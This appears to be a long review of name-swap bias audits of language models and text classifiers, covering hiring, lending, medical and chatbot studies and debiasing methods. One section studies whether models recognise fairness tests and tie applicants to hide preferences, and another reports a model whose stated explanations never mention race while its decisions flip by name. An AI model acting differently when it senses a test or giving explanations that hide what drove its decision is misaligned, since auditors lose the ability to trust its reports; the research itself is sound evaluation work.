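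The argument from average preferences is weak here. Suppose 30% of users named Quynh want an Asian restaurant, compared with 20% of other users. The name then carries some information, but an Asian restaurant would still be the wrong suggestion for 70% of them. The chatbot could serve everyone better by asking what kind of food the user likes or offering several kinds.

The case for using the name is stronger when a chatbot chooses pronouns. Over 98% of Americans called Kimberly are recorded as female, so "she" will nearly always be right in Kimberly's biography, and most users would have something to correct in a neutral draft. A woman who asks for a story may also enjoy a heroine, but that is a guess about her taste, and she can easily ask for one.

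Sometimes the swap itself creates the problem. One user had asked for a new surname "instead of Tokarev". ChatGPT suggested Nguyen when the user was named Quoc and Smith when the user was named Clay, and the crowd workers' average rating was 0.88, higher than for the restaurants. Yet the user arguably wanted a surname that goes well with the first name. The real user had a Russian surname, which neither Quoc nor Clay suggests. A chatbot that gave more weight to the request than to the stored name might have suggested another Russian surname in both cases.

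### Results for newer models

OpenAI has since turned the gender comparison into a standard test. The system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's April 2026 safety report on the model, describes more than 600 requests on which GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias. In each conversation, the user first gives a name ("Hi, I'm Ashley") and then makes a request ("Write a fairytale"). GPT-4o still judges the responses. OpenAI considers these requests about ten times as hard as ordinary ones, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the difference in normal use.

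| Model | Score on the test | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.128 | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.0997 | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.088 | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.112 | 0.0112 |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two models, so the table shows no clear progress across the four.

GPT-5.5's reported value, read as a proportion, is 1.1%, more than ten times the 2024 study's limit of 0.1% for random chats. This doesn't mean the newer model is more biased, because the test uses requests chosen to be difficult, and the user states the name just before the request, which may give it more influence than a name stored in memory. Dividing by ten is also a very rough correction. The values are useful for comparing models on the same test, but not for estimating how many users receive a stereotyped answer.

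Even as a comparison, the test may miss biases that a newer model has developed, because it uses only requests on which GPT-4o mini did badly in the past. The evidence that GPT-4o agrees with people is based on answers from 2024 models. The test also covers only gender. OpenAI used the same test in its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 and presented the results in a chart.

Outsiders can't repeat the original study because its user requests are private. But Eloundou and colleagues published the text they used to give the model a user's profile, so other researchers can run the comparison on public collections of chats. This reproduces Custom Instructions but not Memory, which had about twice the rate of harmful stereotypes.

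## Swapping names in hiring, lending and medical decisions

In a name-swap audit of a language model, a tester submits otherwise identical cases under different names and compares the model's decisions. The design comes from résumé experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's, with a model in place of the employer. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. In each pair, the income, credit score and loan amount match, but one application has a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. If the model's decision is biased, the person named can lose out on a job, a loan or treatment.

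### Contradictory results up to 2025

Audits of earlier models contradicted one another, as Lukk recounts in *FairFund-Bench* (2026). Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, but An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) found that models penalised them. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B favoured women when choosing among several candidates, but proposed lower salaries for women when given one candidate at a time. These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models.

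Lukk suspected that the format of the question explained much of the disagreement. He gave 14 models 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among several claimants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests were identical apart from the names, and $121 if the names were attached to different requests, which made the test harder to notice. The stated cause of the hardship, such as a layoff or heavy drinking, mattered roughly ten times as much as race or gender.

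### The same question in three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal seen in charitable aid also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage, where decisions are regulated and concern lawmakers. For each domain, they took 12 profiles without names from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026). They combined every profile with 40 full names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, to make 480 applications per domain.

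Five models judged the applications: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and two that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They gave single applications ratings from 1 to 5 and yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. The models received 40,726 requests, including those in follow-up experiments.

Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test: whether the difference between Black and white applicants in hiring reverses when applicants are ranked instead of rated. They found that it did not. The table shows the hiring results, where positive values favour Black applicants. The ranking result includes data from a later extension.

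| Format | Black minus white | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | -0.2 percentage points | -0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking of four | +0.008 places | -0.044 to +0.060 |

The researchers had planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). With that many tests, one or two p-values should fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction.

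Some of the 36 differences may still be nonzero. In lending, Black applicants' ratings were 0.045 points higher, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. A difference that clear would arise by chance only two or three times in a thousand, but with 36 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0014 to count as significant. In hiring, the advantage was 0.047 points, equivalent to raising one application in 21 by one point. Lukk's aid study found an advantage in the same direction but about twice as large, at 0.090. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that the data fit a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants in ratings. When they reran two of the models with reasoning switched on, the advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009.

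### What the null results rule out

A test can find no difference because none exists or because the test is too weak to detect one. One check is to add a difference of known size to the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings.

| Planted difference | Recovered difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | -0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | -0.07 to 0.22 |
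| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted values, so the analysis works. But the intervals for planted differences of 0.05 and 0.10 include zero, and the largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study, for Asian claimants, was 0.067 places. The test can therefore detect a large bias, but it hasn't been shown to detect one as small as those in Lukk's study.

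An equivalence test addresses the small differences directly. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference worth worrying about, and then checks whether the whole 90% interval lies inside it:

−margin < estimate − 1.645 × SE and estimate + 1.645 × SE < margin

Here SE is the standard error, the typical random error of the estimate. Vohra and Ravikiran used the published aid effects as margins. Their original hiring rankings were far too imprecise for this, since they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 places or more, so they collected another 12,000 ranked applications. This reduced the standard error to 0.027. The interval was then 0.008 ± 0.044, or −0.036 to 0.052, which is inside the margin of 0.067.

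This is good evidence against a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, although the researchers decided to add data after seeing the first result. The lending and triage rankings were still too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large. The ratings data rule out an advantage of 0.090 points or more in all three domains, but only narrowly in hiring, where the interval reaches 0.084.

They also ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. Black claimants again received higher ratings and Asian claimants lower ranks, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore come from something about the aid requests. Part of it may also come from forcing a choice, because Lukk's models had to put the requests in strict order, while these models could declare ties.

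### When a model recognises the test

The ranking experiment used four kinds of sets. For a sample of requests, Vohra and Ravikiran then showed the model the same request in a new session and asked what its purpose was. The model either chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias" or answered in its own words, depending on the version of the question.

| The four applications | Sets in which all tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
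|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The second row shows that the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which weakens the case that the ties in the first row come from models noticing a racial comparison and hiding their preferences. A tie is the sensible answer to four otherwise identical applications when the instructions allow one, but it doesn't show how the model treats applicants with different qualifications, as it would have to in practice. The models recognised the test in exactly those sets where the applications were otherwise identical, so the experiment can't separate caution from ordinary consistency.

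Vohra and Ravikiran therefore drew all their conclusions about ranking from sets with different profiles. Each racial group appeared equally often with strong and weak profiles and in each position, so they could separate the effect of the names from that of the qualifications.

The last two columns also show that a question can lead models to an answer. When given a list, models labeled 74% of the sets in the bottom row as fairness tests, although these sets contained no racial comparison. Without the list, they did so for 5%. An evaluator who asked the question only with the list would greatly overestimate how often models recognize a disguised audit.

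### Order on the page and an accidental mismatch

The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or about one place every nine rankings. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. The difference could be due to chance, so it is fair to conclude that list order matters at least about as much as a name.

The direction of the order effect varies. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four other models on résumés for jobs in India and found an advantage for applicants listed later. When the stronger of two résumés came first, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it less than half the time. An employer who compares candidates side by side should therefore vary the order. An auditor should too, because the order effect will look like name bias if one group's names always come first.

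Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported another false effect. When they reran part of the hiring test with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to do clearly worse, but the schedule that assigned names to profiles had paired Black names with weaker profiles. Under the original wording, those profiles averaged 2.96, while the profiles paired with white names averaged 3.39. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers compared the groups on the same profiles. An audit that used fewer profiles or reported only group averages could easily have missed the mistake.

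### Elite surnames in Chile

A model may associate a name with social status without using that association in a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured the association and its effect on decisions separately, using Chilean surnames. Earlier research on more than four million residents of Santiago had found that certain surnames cluster in the city's wealthy neighbourhoods. The paper used ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. It included the rare surnames to check that models respond to status and not just to unusual names.

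To measure association, he asked each model to divide 100 points among possible universities or types of secondary school for a person with a given surname. More points for the prestigious options meant a stronger link between the surname and high status. To measure decisions, he wrote 192 profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The same profile appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. Eight models answered 1,032 prompts each.

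| Model | Extra status points for elite over common surnames | Effect on decision scores, in standard deviations | Equivalent to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 | yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | -0.002 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | -0.049 | no |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | -0.021 | yes |
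| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 | no |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | -0.034 | no |

All but the last association are statistically significant. All eight models gave elite surnames more status points than rare surnames, so rarity doesn't explain the pattern. When the models could decline to guess, four always declined. Gemini guessed for every elite surname and for none of the others.

Five models met the equivalence margin of 0.10 standard deviations. The two small GPT models missed it because their estimates were too imprecise, and neither showed an advantage for elite surnames. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a nominally significant advantage, of 0.15 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

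Gemini had the strongest association, at 62 points, but no measurable difference in decisions. A tester who treated that association as evidence of discrimination in admissions would have been wrong about these decisions. Llama had one of the weakest associations and the largest difference in decisions. Across the eight models, association and decision effects had a correlation of 0.20, but this is much less certain than the results for individual models. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.6 to +0.8, and most of the decision effects are so close to zero that there is little to predict.

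Roy and colleagues found a similar split in India. When they asked models to invent names for people in various occupations, only 8% to 11% of the surnames belonged to the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, who make up about 29% of the population. But they found that such surnames had no significant effect when the same models scored résumés.

### Any name compared with no name

The nameless files in the Chilean study separate the effect of a particular surname from the effect of having any name at all. For seven models, adding a name made no difference that survived correction. Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores to every kind of named file:

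| Surname | Change from the nameless file |
|---|---|
| Elite | -2.74 points |
| Common | -3.28 points |
| Rare | -5.81 points |

The change for elite surnames is the sum of two parts:

elite − nameless = (common − nameless) + (elite − common)

-2.74 = -3.28 + 0.54

Qwen scored nearly all files with a name about three points lower than nameless files, and the drop was slightly smaller for elite surnames. A tester who compared only elite surnames with nameless files would therefore have wrongly concluded that Qwen penalises the upper class. The larger drop for rare surnames might indicate a penalty for unusual names, but it comes from a smaller set of profiles and its interval runs from -9.7 to -2.4, so the true drop could be the same as for the others.

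The study's main prompts told the models how to weight the evidence, which left little room for a name to affect the results. However, elite surnames still had no significant effect when the weights were removed. Abdullah X also planned to repeat the tests with other settings, but cancelled the repeats because he had spent $7.10, exceeding his $6.75 limit.

### A small advantage for Black applicants

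The clearest evidence that names still affect decisions comes from a much larger hiring audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). It matched invented applicants to about 6,000 real American job advertisements and asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. To test for racial bias, it had every model judge 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points. Positive values favour white or male applicants, and an asterisk marks gaps significant at the 1% level.

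| Model | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | -0.35 | -5.80* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | -3.01* | -0.84* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | -1.04* | -0.63* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | -0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | -1.60* | -0.67* |

GPT-3.5's racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters had measured among real employers. Nine of the 13 newer models showed a statistically significant preference for Black applicants, and none showed one for white applicants. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suspect that developers' later training caused it. But their evidence for an earlier bias comes from a single model, and they did not test the training itself.

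Vohra and Ravikiran also tested Qwen3.5, and found no racial gap in yes-or-no decisions across their five models. The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because a name can change the decision only for a borderline applicant. Few of the 12 hiring profiles may have been borderline, and the very narrow interval for those decisions suggests that the profile nearly always determined the answer. Gao and colleagues' thousands of different advertisements create many more borderline cases. Even so, Qwen3.5 gave the two applicants different answers in only 5.6% of their pairs, and many of those differences cancelled out.

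Morla and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, using the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran later reused. Across 7,909 decisions by four models, small differences between groups remained statistically significant after correction only in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest each time. These differences were 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation that arose by chance across repeated calls.

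Their first draft reported a much larger disparity. It compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and found that the range was about 2.4 times as large. But the range of six random values is on average 2.25 times as wide as the range of two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six values with two. The same problem makes PSA's ScoreRange grow with the number of names.

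### Pain treatment

Doctors in the United States have long treated pain less thoroughly in Black patients than in white ones, so a model trained on medical text might do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models for this bias, some with several settings. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The researchers prepared six of the cases with a language model's help, and a clinician wrote the other 50. The text either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name.

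Across the whole study, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the clinician's cases, pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points, and all 238 differences were statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of about a quarter of a point. The evidence for equivalence is weaker for opioids, because in nine of the 238 comparisons the study could not rule out a difference of ten percentage points or more in how often models offered one.

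When Young and Matthews corrected only for the comparisons within each model, six differences remained. All six favoured Black patients and came from cases that stated the patient's race. This may be because developers train models to take care with explicit mentions of race. Names may also convey race less reliably, as Tonneau and colleagues found with advice questions.

The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white man, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

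### One unusual name

In the six prepared cases, each group had two names. Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all the other groups slightly higher than that of white men, but nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 higher than those of Todd Walsh, the other white man. If Young and Matthews had used Greg Baker alone, they might have reported that the model takes white men's pain less seriously. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be chance, but that possibility is also a reason not to let one name represent a group.

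Roy and colleagues found no significant caste effect across 80 named versions of each résumé, but individual pairs of names could suggest bias in either direction. One model scored a weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, which has a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname in their classification, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, which does not. Another model gave Sneha Yadav, also from the disadvantaged group, 78 and Sneha Jha, from the other group, 55. The researchers picked out these pairs after seeing the scores.

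A parallel test with 400 first names common among Americans of five backgrounds showed 29 significant differences, all from Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The other three models showed no significant differences, so a test of only one model would have given a different result depending on which model was chosen.

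### Counting changed decisions

Some audits count how many decisions change after a swap, without recording who benefits. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) did this with 11 models and ten kinds of decisions, from loan approvals to criminal sentences. In one case, the name of a man arrested with two grams of marijuana changes from James Smith to Jamal Washington.

In the paper's tests, swapping names or other demographic details changed only 2.2% of decisions. Changing the prestige of a source changed 5.8%, and rephrasing a fact positively or negatively changed 5.0%. In investment decisions, source swaps such as replacing a JP Morgan analyst with an investor's blog changed 22.6%. Trivial edits, such as different punctuation or a synonym, changed about 5%, so the effect of names was no larger than the ordinary instability of the decisions.

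This comparison is evidence against large effects, but it can miss small ones. If the 2.2% of cases that changed all went against the same group, that group would face a gap of 2.2 percentage points, as large as GPT-3.5's racial gap in hiring. Counting the changes by direction, as Gao and colleagues did, would show this gap.

Basu and Chakraborty found a higher rate in 200 cases based on records of real defendants, with GPT-5.2 changing its decision in 7.5% after a demographic swap. The interval (4.6% to 12.0%) includes the 5% rate for trivial edits. The result is a good reason to test more realistic criminal cases, but it is not yet evidence of racial bias.

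A test with too few cases also cannot detect a bias, however large. Young and Matthews tested each difference by reversing the signs of the case averages in every possible combination. Six cases allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. After correction for seven patient groups, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Six cases could not have produced a significant result, so the study needed the 50 clinician-written cases.

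### What the task lets a name do

The answer format limits what an audit can find. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé, Nemotron's scores out of 100 fell for all 14 jobs, but its approval rate when answering yes or no fell for only two. A measure that barely changes when qualifications are removed is unlikely to change when a name is swapped. Equal treatment in yes-or-no answers is therefore weaker evidence than equal treatment in scores, unless the audit includes many borderline applicants.

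The case description can also contain the answer the model is supposed to produce. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time instead of assessing the patient, so the pilot showed almost no difference between patients. They removed the ratings before the main study.

A name can affect free text in more ways than it can affect a score. *Bias in the Tails* attributes name effects in résumé summaries mainly to evaluative wording rather than to the facts the summaries include. An employer could therefore find no bias in a model's scores and still give recruiters summaries that describe equally qualified applicants differently.

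Effects are largest when a task involves guessing something from the name. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models that process mortgage applications, includes the question "Which list of deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin?" Models classified deposits as foreign in 74.0% of cases when the names were non-English. For personal names, the average gap between English and non-English names was 58 percentage points. That is many times larger than any gap in the hiring audits, but the question is about origin, and the model may have little evidence besides the name. If a lender requires extra paperwork for foreign deposits, applicants named Nguyen or Hernandez could face more of it, even if the model approved their loans as often as anyone else's.

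## Making models ignore names and identity terms

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggested two main ways to make a classifier less sensitive to names, though they tried neither in the 2019 paper. One is to swap names in the training data and retrain the model, so that no name predicts a label. The other, for people who can't retrain the model, is to average its scores over many names.

### Averaging over names

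The averaged score of a comment is

average score = mean over n in N of f(xₙ)

The "I hate" sentences had toxicity scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.69. Averaging gives all four a score of 0.78. A website with a threshold of 0.75 would hide all of them, instead of only the ones about Timberlake and Perry. With a threshold of 0.80, it would publish all of them. Averaging ensures that the four sentences are treated the same, but it can't show whether 0.78 is the right score.

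Averaging requires one model call per name, so a list of 100 names would have turned Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day into 50 billion calls. A fixed list of ten names would also give identical scores whichever name a comment contained, with a tenth as many calls. A single stand-in name would also work, but its associations would then affect every comment's score.

The larger problem is that averaging also removes differences that should stay. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" would get the same score. PSA can't detect this mistake, because ScoreDev and ScoreRange are zero for any system that discards the name.

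### Three ways to train a classifier

Garg and colleagues tested what happens when developers force a classifier to ignore identity terms. They trained toxicity classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 identity terms in training and held back another 15, including three two-word phrases, to see whether the effect would carry over to new terms.

They compared three methods. Masking replaces every listed term with the same marker, so the classifier can tell that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with other terms swapped in and gives each copy the original's label. The third method, counterfactual logit pairing, penalises the classifier for reacting to a swap:

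total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction, y is the label from the human raters, and x′ is the comment after a randomly chosen swap. The classifier's raw output g, called a logit, can be any number, and the formula f = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The ordinary classifier's scores of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" and 0.02 for "Some people are straight" correspond to logits of about 3.9 and -3.9, so this pair would add about 7.8λ to the loss. A larger λ gives equal outputs more weight relative to correct ones.

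Garg and colleagues trained each version ten times and averaged the results. They measured the score gaps on comments from a different forum, where people mentioned identity groups more often.

| Method | Non-toxic comments, training terms | Non-toxic comments, held-out terms | Toxic comments, training terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
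| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Masking removes the gap by design, and the strong penalty nearly removed it. Augmentation, the method closest to swapping names in the training data, hardly helped. On non-toxic template sentences, it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

None of the methods worked well on terms that were missing from the training list. The strong penalty reduced the gap for these terms by only a sixth, and masking left it almost unchanged. A developer would therefore need to start with a nearly complete list of terms and keep updating it as language changes.

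Equal scores can also be equally wrong. The table shows how each method changed the scores of five sentences that begin "Some people are" and end with the word at the top of the column:

| Method | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Masking | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
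| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the masked classifier would hide four of these five harmless sentences, while the ordinary one would hide only the first. The marker had become a sign of toxicity and scored 0.54 on its own. "Christian" was not affected because it was one of the held-out terms. The classifier with the penalty gave single identity terms an average score of 0.12.

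### Fewer false alarms and more missed abuse

Overall performance hardly changed, with all versions scoring an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 on Wikipedia comments. AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. But many of these comments mention no group. On comments with identity terms, the versions with smaller gaps recognised more harmless comments but caught fewer toxic ones.

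The missed abuse was also spread less evenly across identity terms. Under ordinary training, the share of toxic comments the classifier caught differed by an average of 8.2 percentage points between two identity terms. The difference grew to 11.2 points with the strong penalty and 11.4 with masking. Both versions would score nearly perfectly on a swap test despite these wider gaps in protection from abuse.

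Some of this loss comes from asymmetric counterfactuals, where the identity term makes the comment toxic. Under the strong penalty, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments it had previously caught, and 27 of them were asymmetric counterfactuals. None of the 20 toxic comments it newly caught were. Garg and colleagues attribute a large part of the loss to these cases, but they don't explain the other 56 newly missed comments.

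They also tried to protect such cases by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but with λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The penalty had made the lists of numbers that represent different identity terms much more similar, so the classifier could hardly distinguish "gay" from "straight" in either harmless comments or insults. The lists' average similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.25 after ordinary training and 0.81 after training with a strong version of the restricted penalty.

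The weak penalty looks like the best compromise. It halved the gap on non-toxic comments and slightly reduced the differences between groups in how much abuse the classifier caught, to 7.8 points.

### Swapping several words at once

Masking "Christian" in "She is a Christian, who visits Church" leaves "Church" as a clue to her religion. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) swapped such words one at a time and also in combination, as in changing "She is going to church" to "He is going to temple". He measured the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one swap changed the label. On a set of online comments, the flip rate was 3.11% with single swaps alone and 4.38% with combinations added.

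The second set of swaps includes all of the first, so its flip rate could not be lower, yet he presents the higher rate as evidence of a better method. ScoreRange likewise cannot fall when a tester adds names.

Lohia then retrained the classifier on the swapped texts whose predicted label had changed, giving each the label predicted for its original. When tested on single swaps alone, which is the fairest comparison, the classifier's flip rate fell from 3.13% to 2.75% after retraining with single swaps and to 2.4% after retraining with combinations. Accuracy fell by about 3% in both cases.

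Some swaps change far more than a person's group. Lohia's lists replace "god" with "devil", "police" with "civilian" and "medication" with "hindrance". He also replaced some words that had influenced the prediction with their opposites while keeping the old label, so "polite" could become "rude". A classifier trained on such pairs learns to ignore meaning as well as identity, and ignoring either one lowers its flip rate.

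Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, replaced word lists with human rewriting. Over five months, 524 crowd workers helped produce 98,583 pairs of texts in which one version changes a person's gender, race or age. One worker, for example, changed Queen Victoria to "King Victor" and adjusted all the pronouns in the passage. The researchers then trained a language model to do this rewriting. It produced "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek", where an earlier tool had written "him friends cheek".

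They used the rewriter on the 160 gigabytes of text used to train RoBERTa and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. They also rewrote the smaller datasets used to train both models for particular tasks. The table shows how many predictions changed, averaged over five tasks, when the rewriter altered the test texts. It also shows the models' performance on six tasks.

| Model | Task data | Changed predictions | Average task score |
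|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | original | 4.66% | 84.29 |
| RoBERTa | rewritten | 3.23% | 83.91 |
| FairBERTa | original | 3.57% | 84.65 |
| FairBERTa | rewritten | 3.19% | 84.09 |

Rewriting the task data alone achieved nearly all of the reduction, and it takes far less computation than training a new model from scratch. But the same rewriter produced both the training and test texts, so a model could improve by adapting to that rewriter's particular kind of edit.

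Tests that didn't use the rewriter gave mixed results. FairBERTa showed fewer stereotyped word associations. But on a test that compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, its preference for racial stereotypes rose from 53.9% to 57.6%, where 50% is neutral. Qian and colleagues warn against declaring a model fair because it passes their test. They also advise caution with hate speech, where changing the group a sentence mentions can change its correct label.

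### Telling a model not to discriminate

Companies that use a general-purpose language model usually can't retrain it, but they can instruct it not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that such instructions nearly eliminated name effects. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the instructions still worked when the prompt resembled a real hiring task.

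They used 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, varied the name and pronouns, and asked the model whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, the longest of which explained that favouring any group would be unfair. In the realistic version, the prompt also described an employer such as Meta or General Motors, with text from its careers page, and sometimes asked the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants.

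With the simple prompt, racial gaps in interview rates were below about 2 percentage points. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points. All the gaps favoured Black applicants over white applicants and women over men. They persisted after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

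Asking for a brief explanation before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt restricted selection to top applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision reversed on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. For one of these résumés, from a military technician, the explanation described the experience as transferable when the applicant was Tamika Williams, but expressed doubt that it was good enough when he was Todd Baker.

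Karvonen and Marks attribute the instructions' failure to the realistic detail, but the acceptance rate changed as well. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants under the simple prompt, which left few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. Mistral accepted only 40% under the realistic prompt. The instructions may therefore have been weaker than they seemed, and the simple test may have had too few borderline cases to reveal it. Either explanation is a reason for employers to test the exact prompt and selection rate they will use.

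*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports similar results from an automated search for biases in the same data. The search found a preference for women in five of seven models and effects of Black-sounding names in five.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks then removed information about race and gender inside the model. As a language model reads a text, it represents each piece of it as a long list of numbers, v. Researchers can look for a direction in these lists along which texts about white and Black people differ most clearly. The method has four steps:

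1. Average the lists for texts about each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every list to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If texts about white people average 4 and texts about Black people average 2, b is 3. A list at position 4.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2.2 moves up by 0.8, so both end at 3. Their components at right angles to u stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model.

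*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), an earlier paper by Nguyen and Tan, reduced bias by about half, but its edit worked poorly when the prompt changed. Karvonen and Marks therefore took their directions from artificial scenarios and tested them on real résumés. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

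The edit also worked when the résumé signalled race through a college instead of a name. Before the edit, the models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit reduced this gap using a direction learned from other texts, whereas masking names could not have reduced it.

The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

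| Model | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, realistic prompt | Accepted, realistic prompt with edit | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 39.7% | 32.9% | -0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% | -0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.8% | 83.1% | 86.7% | -1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.6% | 53.5% | 67.0% | -3.71 |

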